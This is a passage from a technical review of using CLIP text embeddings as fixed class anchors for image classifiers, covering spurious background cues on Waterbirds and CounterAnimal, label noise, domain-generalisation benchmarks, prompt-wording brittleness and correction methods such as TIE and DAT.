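# CLIP text embeddings as fixed class anchors for image classifiers: effects on spurious correlations and label noise under domain shift

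## Text anchors, spurious cues and domain shift: the background

A text anchor is a fixed vector of several hundred numbers that represents the name of a class in image classification. A text neural network computes it once from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Since 2023, several research groups have used text anchors as training targets, adjusting an image classifier until the vector it produces for every dog picture points in the same direction as the anchor for "dog". They want a classifier that responds to the dog regardless of the lawn behind it or the style of the drawing, and that tolerates occasional wrong labels.

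### From a class name to a vector

Most of these anchors come from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector in the same space, so a program can measure how close any picture is to any phrase. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with accompanying text.

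Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 picture-text pairs, which gives about a billion possible combinations of picture and text. Training raises the cosine for the 32,768 real pairs and lowers it for the rest. More exactly, CLIP assigns each picture a probability for every text in the batch, and the loss grows as the probability of the true text falls. CLIP then does the same calculation for each text across all the pictures, and the final loss is the average of the two.

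CLIP's training data doesn't mark which part of a picture the caption describes. If most pictures with the word "gull" in the caption also show the sea, training pulls the vector for "gull" towards both gulls and the sea. This bears on the case for text anchors, which rests on the idea that a class name has no background.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, set out the recipe for an anchor step by step:

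1. Put the class name into a template: "a photo of a dog".
2. Split the phrase into tokens (words or pieces of words), and give each token a vector that also records its position.
3. Run these vectors through the text encoder, a transformer, in which every token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The output at a special last token summarises the phrase.
4. Map that output into the shared space and divide it by its own length.

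The division in the last step is called normalisation. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Normalisation keeps only a vector's direction, and the cosine of two normalised vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Putting the class name in a template measurably improves accuracy. Web captions are rarely a single word, and a bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. Radford and colleagues found that "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name. Averaging the vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points and still gave one vector per class.

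### The zero-shot rule

With one anchor per class, CLIP can classify pictures for a task on which nobody has trained it, which is what "zero-shot" means. Let z be the vector of the picture, tₖ the anchor of class k, and τ (the temperature) a small positive number. The probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(cos(z, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, tⱼ)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. This function, a softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

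In a made-up example, a picture of a dog has cosines of 0.27 with the anchor for "dog", 0.24 with "horse" and 0.21 with "giraffe". At τ = 0.01 the scores are 27, 24 and 21, which give probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At τ = 0.07 the same cosines give 48.2%, 31.4% and 20.4%. The class with the closest anchor has the highest probability at any temperature, but a low temperature turns small differences in angle into large differences in confidence. CLIP learned its temperature in training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01 because training became unstable.

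The rule is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights come from text. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the training photographs, matching the original ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network), which had used all of them. On most datasets, though, it fell 10 to 25 percentage points short of a linear classifier trained with full labels. Further training is meant to close that gap, but training on a particular dataset can teach the classifier to rely on misleading cues.

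### The waterbird on land

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

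The background is then a **spurious cue**, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. A bird classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training pictures correctly.

Average accuracy hides this. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so in a test set with the same proportions, a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose just 1.2 points. Researchers therefore split the test pictures into groups, one for each combination of class and cue, and report **worst-group accuracy**, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

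The 60.0% figure depends on the training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same kind of training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%, and with a strong penalty on large weights it was 21.3%. Researchers comparing a new method with ordinary training on Waterbirds can therefore choose from a wide range of baselines. The score also depends on which birds make up the rare group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within that group, and the worst-group accuracy of one existing method, PDE, dropped by about 34.7%.

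The same paper includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so the original contains some wrong ones. **Label noise** means wrong training labels. In the usual model, each correct label is replaced by another class with probability p. The noise is symmetric if every wrong class is equally likely and asymmetric if the swaps are between classes that people confuse. Dai and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of real-world data have corrupted labels.

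Label noise and spurious cues make each other worse. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. If 10% of all labels were flipped at random, about 350 of these landbirds would be labeled "waterbird", while about 50 real waterbirds on land would keep that label. The mislabeled landbirds would outnumber these real waterbirds, which contradict the background cue, by about seven to one.

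**Domain shift** is a change between training and test images in style, place or source, with the classes unchanged. For the gull, it could be a move from photographs to sketches, or from a camera on the beach to one at an inland rubbish tip. The second move also breaks the link between gulls and water. Spurious cues matter under domain shift because a cue that was reliable in the training domains may be absent or reversed in the next one. Researchers usually assume that the images change but the correct label for any given image does not. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) calls a change in the images covariate shift and a change in the correct label for a given image concept shift. If a circle counts as class A in training and as class B in the test, no classifier can learn this without information about the test domain.

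### Testing on an unseen domain

Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several domains so that it does well on one not seen in training. The standard test leaves one domain out. PACS, for example, contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of training on the first three and testing on the sketches. The full test repeats this with each of the other domains left out. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that ordinary training scored 97.8% when the photos were left out, 88.1% for the paintings, 79.1% for the sketches and 78.0% for the cartoons. Papers quote the average of these scores for a dataset, here 85.7%.

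Choosing the learning rate and similar settings also requires images to evaluate them on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method state how it makes this choice. Their main option sets aside part of the training domains. Using images from the test domain instead raised scores by about 2 points, but they do not consider this a valid benchmark because those images would not be available in practice.

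Zhang and colleagues object to the leave-one-out test itself. They argue that it is a compromise researchers make because existing datasets have few domains, and that it tests each trained model on only one new distribution. Their own dataset has ten domains shared by all classes, so a test can hold out several at once.

The table lists the datasets that recur below. The first five come from DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) still used this standard set.

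| Dataset | Images | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Style: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Source: four collections of photographs |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 household and office objects | Style: art, clipart, product shots, ordinary photos |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10, wild animals | Place: four camera-trap locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Style: six, from photos to quick drawings |
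| NICO++ | 232,400 | 80 | Context: grass, water, dim light and others |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 (training) | 2 | Background: water or land |
| CelebA | 162,770 (training) | 2, blond or dark hair | Gender, which goes with hair colour in training |

CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has the same structure as Waterbirds. Only 1,387 of its training pictures show blond men, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

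The methods that serve as baselines are these:

- ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training. It pools all the training data and minimises the average loss.
- A linear probe leaves the image encoder frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features.
- Mixup trains on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportion. In domain generalisation the two usually come from different domains.
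- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of whichever group or domain is doing worst. It needs to know the group of every training picture.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which one and the same linear classifier is the best choice in every training domain.
- VREx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), adds a penalty on the variance of the loss across training domains, even if this means a higher loss in the easiest one.

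ERM is simple but hard to beat. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks under equal conditions, and no method outperformed ERM by more than one point on average. Across seven datasets, ERM averaged 67.0%, Mixup 67.1%, IRM 66.0% and GroupDRO 65.5%.

A model's starting weights make far more difference. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 28.0% over five DomainBed datasets for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, against 73.6% for a model that started from CLIP. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining does not account for all of the gap. Still, any method that uses CLIP benefits from its pretraining on 400 million images, so comparing it with an ERM baseline that lacks this pretraining is a poor way to measure what the text anchors themselves contribute.

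### Why a class name might help

Text anchors give every gull in the training set the same target, whichever domain the picture comes from. That target is the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a gull", which has no words for sea, forest or pencil strokes. The hope is that pulling the features of all these pictures towards one point will remove the differences between them.

The main supporting measurement comes from *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* by Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), who went on to train image networks against fixed text anchors. They used normalised mutual information to measure how much information the vectors from different encoders contain about a PACS picture's class and about its domain. The score is 0 if the vectors contain no information about the label in question and 1 if they determine it completely.

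For the text side, they used captions of each picture written by LLaVA, a captioning model, rather than bare class names. These captions include words for style such as "a painting of" or "a cartoon of". Even so, the text vectors held almost no information about the domain, both with CLIP's text encoder and with MPNet and MiniLM, two language models without an image side. The image vectors, however, held a good deal of information about the domain alongside the class, whether they came from a standard vision transformer (ViT), CLIP's image encoder or DINOv2, an image network trained without labels.

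Using captions makes this a harder test than necessary, and the agreement between three text encoders suggests that the pattern is not specific to CLIP. But "almost no information" is probably an overstatement. Measures of this type usually start by clustering the vectors, and the clusters reflect whatever dominates the vectors. A small classifier trained to detect the words "a cartoon of" from a caption vector would very likely succeed. PACS also varies style rather than background, so the result is not direct evidence about the gull in the forest.

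An anchor made from a class name carries no information about a picture's domain because it is the same vector for every picture. A random vector also has this property, so this is not evidence that the meaning of the text helps. Some of the later experiments use random anchors to see how much the meaning adds.

Even if a text anchor contains no background information, the image features trained towards it may still depend on the background. On Waterbirds, a network can move 95% of the waterbirds towards the right anchor by detecting water. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge that a large network can learn a separate way to reach the same anchor for each domain, so they add further terms to their loss. The anchor itself may also contain background information, given how CLIP learned its text vectors, and CLIP's own text classifier does make mistakes on pictures with misleading backgrounds.

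Sometimes an object's surroundings also help identify it. In Lyou and colleagues' OfficeHome experiments, the anchored network mistook an oven for a printer and a trash can for a bucket, while a competing model that also learned from CLIP's image features classified both correctly. The aim is to remove only the misleading cues, but a class name doesn't indicate which cues those are.

### Three uses of an anchor

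Papers on text anchors often describe them as one idea, but an anchor can do three different jobs, and they call for different evidence.

**The anchor as the classifier.** This approach keeps the zero-shot rule and trains only the image encoder. The loss for a picture with label k is −log p(k), with p(k) as defined above, and at test time the model predicts the class of the closest anchor. This setup alone does not protect against wrong labels. In the worked example at τ = 0.01, the dog picture has a loss of 0.05 under its correct label. If it is mislabelled "horse", the loss rises to 3.05, and training pulls its embedding strongly towards the wrong anchor.

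**The anchor as a regulariser.** The network has an ordinary classifier with weights of its own, and the anchor only adds a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − λ · cos(z, tₖ)

The second term is an alignment loss that grows as the feature z points away from the anchor of its label, and λ sets how much it counts. The anchors are not used at test time. Radford and colleagues had tried a related penalty in 2021 that kept a learned classifier's weights close to the text anchors when there were few training examples. Their search for the best penalty strength often chose a value so large that the learned classifier was simply the zero-shot one.

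**The anchor as a measure of trust in a label.** A picture whose feature lies far from the anchor of its label may have the wrong label, so it should count for less. Dai and colleagues turn this into a weight for each picture i in a batch:

wᵢ = exp(s · cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the cosine between the picture's feature and the anchor of its label, and s sets how sharply the weights differ. Suppose three pictures carry the label "waterbird": a gull at sea with a cosine of 0.8, a mallard on a lake with 0.7, and a sparrow in a forest, wrongly labelled, with 0.2. With s = 5 their weights are 60%, 37% and 3%, and the error all but disappears from training. A correctly labelled gull in a bamboo forest could score 0.2 as well, if the features still follow the background. It would then get the same 3%, although it is one of the 56 pictures from which the network could have learned to ignore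 the forest.

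## CLIP's own text classifier on images with misleading backgrounds

The simplest use of text anchors is zero-shot classification, which requires no training on the task. The anchors would be promising targets for training other networks if this classifier ignored backgrounds. Otherwise, networks trained towards them may also rely on backgrounds.

### Waterbirds without training

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, ran OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds test images. It correctly classified 88.3% of the waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, accuracy fell from 99.1% on land to 90.5% on water.

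CLIP classifies waterbirds less accurately on land and landbirds less accurately on water, so the background seems to shift its answer towards the class that usually appears there. If forests merely hid the birds, CLIP would classify landbirds more accurately on water.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let z be the vector of the picture, t₁ the anchor for "waterbird" and t₂ the anchor for "landbird". CLIP answers "waterbird" if z · (t₁ − t₂) is positive. Now suppose that z is the sum of a part o, which comes from the bird, and a part b, which comes from the background. Then

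z · (t₁ − t₂) = o · (t₁ − t₂) + b · (t₁ − t₂)

The last term is the influence of the background. It is zero if the image encoder leaves the background out of the vector, so that b is zero, or if the difference between the two anchors is perpendicular to b, as it would be if the class-name embeddings contained no background information. Real image vectors don't separate exactly into these parts, but the Waterbirds results suggest that neither condition holds for CLIP.

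Ranasinghe and colleagues tried to fix the problem in the image encoder. CLIP's usual image encoder cuts a picture into patches and combines them into one vector, which mixes the bird with the background. Their model, CLIPpy, instead takes the largest value of each entry across all the patch vectors. It also starts from pretrained networks, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They compared CLIPpy with a standard CLIP that they trained themselves.

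| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| Standard CLIP, retrained | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

CLIPpy loses only 2.0 and 4.1 points on the wrong background, while the retrained CLIP loses about 32. CLIPpy's text encoder also had a better initialization, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image-side changes. Still, the results show that a model can use text anchors as its classifier and be much less sensitive to the background than CLIP.

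These figures come from an unusual procedure. Ranasinghe and colleagues replaced the anchor for "waterbird" with the average of the text vectors for dozens of species names, from the Laysan albatross to the mallard, and did the same for landbirds. They then compared each part of the picture with these averages, discarded the parts closest to the word "background", and classified the picture from the rest. This suits a model like CLIPpy, which retains information about where objects are in the picture. The researchers warn that the results vary substantially with the choice of names, so CLIP's score of 70.1% is specific to this procedure and these names.

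*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) later reported higher worst-group accuracies of 83.6% for a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) and 72.9% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way reached 60.0%, while GroupDRO, which trains on the dataset with group labels, reaches 89.9%. CLIP's text classifier was not trained on any of the Waterbirds training images, yet its worst-group accuracy is higher than that of ordinary training, though lower than that of GroupDRO, which was designed for this problem.

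Rubinstein and colleagues then removed the background. They used a segmentation network to separate the objects in each picture, placed each object on plain grey, cropped the picture around it and enlarged the result. CLIP classified the crop that was supposed to contain the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0%, which seems to suggest that the anchors work almost perfectly without the background.

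But Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct answer to choose the crop, taking the one for which CLIP gave the true class the highest probability. With only two classes and several crops per picture, CLIP will often classify at least one crop correctly by chance. They offer this version as a diagnostic and do not recommend it for practical use. When they instead chose the crop on which five CLIP models were, on average, most confident in their predictions, worst-group accuracy was 86.8%, a gain of 3.2 points.

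Some evidence also suggests that the anchors themselves contain background. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, measured the distance from the anchor for "a photo of a waterbird" to each group of Waterbirds pictures. On average, the anchor was closer to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land, which fits the worry about the gull and the sea. However, their distance is not the cosine that CLIP uses to classify, and it takes each group's spread into account, so a widely scattered group can count as close even if its centre is far away.

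### Text anchors against a trained linear classifier

Comparing the zero-shot classifier with a linear probe on the same frozen image encoder is a fairer test of the text embeddings. Both use the same image vectors, so any difference in robustness must come from the classifier weights.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on ImageNet. They first ranked the images in each class by how strongly a spurious cue appeared in them. The otter images, for example, ranged from otters surrounded by water to otters on dry land. To find the cues, they used an ImageNet network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, because people can interpret such a network's features more easily. Annotators looked at the five most important features for each of the 1,000 classes and marked 630 of these 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious,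 affecting 357 classes.

For each class, Wang and colleagues then took the ten validation pictures with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest, and compared models' accuracy on the two sets. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the weak-cue set. Models that did better on one set usually did better on the other, so the researchers fitted a line that predicts a model's weak-cue accuracy from its strong-cue accuracy. They called a model's distance above this line its effective robustness.

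Zero-shot CLIP was much more accurate under distribution shift than the trend among standard ImageNet models would predict from its ImageNet accuracy. This advantage, called effective robustness, dropped significantly when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet replaced the text anchors, with the image encoder unchanged. The image vectors still contained the information the text classifier had used, but the trained weights relied more on spurious cues.

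This test covers only some of the possible cues, though. Wang and colleagues found them with a network trained on ImageNet, so a linear classifier trained on ImageNet can learn the same cues directly. CLIP's text anchors, however, reflect correlations in web captions. In the study, zero-shot CLIP's worst-affected classes matched those of other models less closely than any other model type's did, so CLIP may have weaknesses of its own that the rankings do not measure.

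Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such weaknesses by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few learned directions, here 64 out of 30,000. Many of these directions correspond to something people can recognise, such as clip art or a watermark. For each class name, they estimated how much each direction contributed to the cosine similarity between a picture and the text anchor, and recorded the usual contribution for real pictures of the class. They then searched high-scoring pictures of other classes for directions that contributed more than three standard deviations above their usual amount, and inspected those pictures by hand.

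This search turned up more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involved writing in the picture.
- 57 involved spurious visual cues.

Dreyer and colleagues next tested how well different classifiers could tell real pictures of a class from these distractors. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random picture of the class scores higher than a random distractor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text classifiers did better than linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors when the distractors had spurious cues, but significantly worse when they involved ambiguous words or writing in the picture. Larger CLIP models did better on every kind of distractor.

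The ambiguous words favour the linear classifiers, because they came from a search for the text classifier's mistakes, and a classifier that uses no text would be expected to avoid many of those. The spurious cues favour the text classifier, because they include 50 that earlier researchers had catalogued as harmful in ImageNet, and a classifier trained on ImageNet is likely to learn them. The linear classifiers also had only about 50 training pictures per class, because Dreyer and colleagues fitted them to the ImageNet test set. More data might have improved them but would not have removed the correlations.

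In the same work, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell melanomas from harmless spots, using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The classifier learned to associate a red tint in the background with harmless spots. When they made the test pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They did not test a text classifier on the redder pictures, so the result is evidence of a weakness in the linear classifier but does not show that text anchors avoid it.

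Overall, the evidence favours text anchors over trained linear weights when the cue is specific to the training set, probably because the anchors are computed without that set. A network trained towards the anchors is fitted to the training set, so it may not share this advantage.

### The dispute over CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a benchmark that tests how CLIP handles misleading cues in its own training data rather than ImageNet's. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in two sets. The "common" set has typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and the "counter" set has rarer ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP models do consistently worse on the counter set, and the original interpretation was that they rely on the background.

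To test whether the background causes the whole gap, Rubinstein and colleagues removed it from both sets, leaving only the animal on plain grey. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Because more than half of it remained, they conclude that the counter pictures are harder to classify regardless of background. The background may not account for all of the other 6.5 points either, since the animals were also cropped and enlarged, which evens out differences in size.

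In the same test with AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes an outline of the object as an extra input, the gap fell only slightly, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still processes the background, and the outline only indicates where the object is.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined individual mistakes instead. They point out that CounterAnimal divides pictures into easy and hard based on CLIP's accuracy, which can fall for many reasons. An animal may be small, seen from an odd angle, or easy to confuse with a similar species.

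Their method groups the patches of a picture into clusters and blocks the image encoder from using one cluster at a time. The more this lowers the image's cosine similarity to the text anchor, the more important the cluster is. They compare the resulting map of important regions with an outline of the animal, and count a mistake as background-driven if those regions lie mostly in the background. For the remaining mistakes, they ask OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look alike.

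CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the mistakes on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set were background-driven. By these figures, background-driven mistakes affect about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Across the benchmark, 60.4% of mistakes were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

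This estimate is probably too low. The jaguar and cheetah classes can have almost the same score, so a small contribution from the background may cause a mistake even though most of the evidence comes from the animal. The method would count that mistake as a confusion between similar classes.

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, COVAR, gives a reason to suspect this. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 23.78 points on average, with little change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others.

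OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 52.2% of these edited pictures correctly. The region maps attributed 15.6% of its mistakes to the background, or about 7.5% of all the pictures, far less than the 23.78-point drop in accuracy. The maps probably miss some of the background's effect, and would miss most of it if the editing changed nothing else. But the editing probably also damaged the objects, in which case the drop exaggerates the background's influence. The published figures don't separate these two explanations.

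Viewpoint and scale also matter a lot. On COVAR, the same model's accuracy was 26.1% when the viewpoint also changed and 25.0% when the size of the object also changed. The new viewpoints barely altered the share of background-driven mistakes (16.8%), but the change of scale more than doubled it, to 33.9%. The effect of scale is therefore partly an effect of the background. A small animal takes up fewer patches, so the bird's part of the vector, o, gets weaker and the background's part, b, gets stronger.

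Better models reduce the number of mistakes more than they change this mix. The most accurate of the 18 models in the study, trained on a filtered set of web pictures, correctly classified 65.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds. According to the region maps, 15.9% of its mistakes were due to the background, almost the same share as for OpenAI's much smaller model.

CLIP does rely on backgrounds, but the accuracy gap between CounterAnimal's two sets of images overstates how much, probably by a factor of two or more.

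### How much the wording matters

A text anchor is the vector for one particular phrase, and another phrase with the same meaning gives a different vector. To test how wording affects image search, *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) slightly altered 190 search queries and compared how seven CLIP-type models ranked about a million video frames before and after. Instability averaged 0.568 on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (nothing in common), with more weight on the top of the list.

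Synonyms and paraphrases changed the rankings a lot, as did cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords. Shuffling the remaining words had less effect, which suggests that the text encoders respond more to which words are present than to their order. Switching between upper and lower case made no difference for most of the models, but even a full stop at the end of a query could change the results.

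Tran and Rossetto also compared these changes with how far the text vector had moved. They defined brittleness as

B = log(instability × D / d)

where d is the cosine distance between the original and the altered query, and D is the average distance between two different queries. Edits that moved the vector further generally changed the ranking more. But brittleness was highest for trivial edits such as punctuation, which hardly moved the vector and still rearranged the results out of proportion.

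Small changes in prompt wording should affect a classifier less than a search engine. In a search over a million frames, thousands can have nearly the same score, so a tiny movement of the text vector reorders them. A classifier with a handful of classes is correct as long as the right anchor stays closest to the image embedding. Its prediction also depends only on the differences between anchors, so if adding a full stop to each prompt shifts t₁ and t₂ by the same vector, z · (t₁ − t₂) doesn't change. Replacing one class name with a synonym is riskier because it moves only that class's anchor.

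Dreyer and colleagues measured how wording affects classification. They put the class name into templates such as "an image of a …", used a longer version of the name, or did both. The table gives the change in AUROC against each kind of distractor, with the standard error.

| Distractor | Template | Longer name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
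| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the picture | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

A fuller class name helps to clarify whether "crane" means the bird or the machine, but none of the wording changes made a measurable difference against spurious cues. More careful wording is therefore unlikely to remove the association with water from CLIP's text embedding of "waterbird".

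### Correcting the vectors when the cue has a name

Another option is to put the cue itself into words. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, use the text encoder to find the direction of "land background" and then move the image vectors away from it. Their method, TIE, leaves CLIP's weights and the class anchors unchanged. For Waterbirds it works like this:

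1. Encode a phrase for each value of the cue, "a photo with a land background" and "a photo with a water background", and normalise the resulting vectors. Call them v(land) and v(water).
2. Take the pictures with a land background and compute the average of h · v(land), where h is the vector of a picture. Call this average λ(land). Do the same for water.
3. Replace the vector h of each land picture with h − λ(land) · v(land), and shift the water pictures in the same way along v(water).
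4. Classify the shifted vectors with the usual class anchors.

A made-up example with two numbers per vector shows the effect. The first number represents the background, positive for land and negative for water. The second represents the bird, positive for waterbirds. The anchor for "waterbird" is (−0.6, 0.8) and the anchor for "landbird" is (0.6, −0.8), so both contain some background. A waterbird on land has the vector (0.9, 0.3). Its score is −0.30 for "waterbird" and +0.30 for "landbird", so CLIP misclassifies it. If v(land) is (1, 0) and λ(land) is 0.8, the shifted vector is (0.1, 0.3). The scores become +0.18 and −0.18, so CLIP classifies the image correctly.

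TIE moves every land picture by the same amount, so the differences among land pictures stay the same. An earlier method, RoboShot, instead removes each picture's component along the cue's direction. In a simplified mathematical model by Lu and colleagues, RoboShot has higher worst-group accuracy than TIE only if the text gives the cue's direction almost perfectly. Otherwise RoboShot's accuracy drops quickly, while TIE is less sensitive to the error. An imperfect direction is more realistic, since a phrase such as "land background" may also reflect the birds that live there.

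The same model gives an idea of how much a correction can help. The background and the bird each contribute +1 or −1 to the image vector, plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the classifier gives the bird β times as much weight as the background. Accuracy on the worst group is Φ((β − 1)/√(1 + β²)) before the correction, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(β/√(1 + β²)) after a shift along exactly the right direction. With β = 2, it rises from 67% to 81%, while accuracy on the groups with matching backgrounds falls from 91% to 81% because the background no longer helps them.

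Lu and colleagues report significantly better worst-group accuracy on real data than with earlier zero-shot methods. They tested on Waterbirds, CelebA, and skin lesion, chest X-ray and satellite images.

TIE requires the background of every test picture to be known, because it shifts land and water pictures in different directions. A second version, TIE*, uses CLIP to infer the background by comparing the picture with the two background phrases. If the inferred background is wrong, the shift can make the classification worse. For example, if CLIP mistook the background of the waterbird in the example for water, with v(water) = (−1, 0) and λ(water) = 0.8, the shift would move the picture to (1.7, 0.3) and lower its "waterbird" score from −0.30 to −0.78.

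Hasanebrahimi and colleagues object that the size of the shift also has to come from data for the particular task. Their 2026 alternative, DAT, corrects the scores rather than the image vectors. It collects an equal number of reference pictures for each combination of class and background and writes a phrase for each combination, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background". For a test picture, it then computes

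corrected score = s / (D + ε)^λ

Here s is the cosine between the picture and the phrase for the group, and D measures how atypical the picture is of that group's reference pictures. The exponent λ, unrelated to the λ in TIE, sets the strength of the correction, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

To calculate D, DAT finds the picture's k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It divides the picture's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour by each neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour, then averages the results. D is about 1 for a picture in the middle of the group and larger for an outlier. Suppose a picture of a waterbird on land has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the phrase for landbirds on land and 0.24 with the phrase for waterbirds on land. If D is 1.25 for the first group and 1.0 for the second, then with λ = 1 the corrected scores are 0.20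 and 0.24, so the waterbird phrase now scores higher. The full method also averages each class's scores across backgrounds and predicts the class with the highest individual or average score.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that DAT consistently improves both worst-group and average accuracy across several datasets and models. However, DAT uses more information than TIE*, because its reference pictures come from the training or validation set and have class labels. The researchers still call it zero-shot because it changes no weights, but it would not suit a task with no labelled pictures.

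| Method | Background of each test picture | Other pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| TIE | Supplied by the user | A sample with known backgrounds, to set the shift |
| TIE* | Guessed by CLIP | A sample without labels, to set the shift |
| DAT | Not needed | Reference pictures labelled by class and background |
| DAT* | Not needed | Reference pictures labelled by class; CLIP guesses the background |

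All four versions need a list of the possible cues in words. This is easy on Waterbirds, because the dataset's creators chose the backgrounds. In the melanoma example, Dreyer and colleagues discovered the red tint only by inspecting the features the trained classifier relied on. They then estimated the tint's direction from pictures with more and less red, without using any text, and trained a new classifier on image vectors shifted along that direction by random amounts. Making the pictures redder lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the original classifier.

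## Fixed class names and wrong labels in prompt tuning

Prompt tuning leaves both of CLIP's encoders and the class name unchanged and trains the rest of the prompt. It replaces "a photo of a" with 16 vectors in front of the name and adjusts them on labelled pictures. These vectors don't have to correspond to real words.

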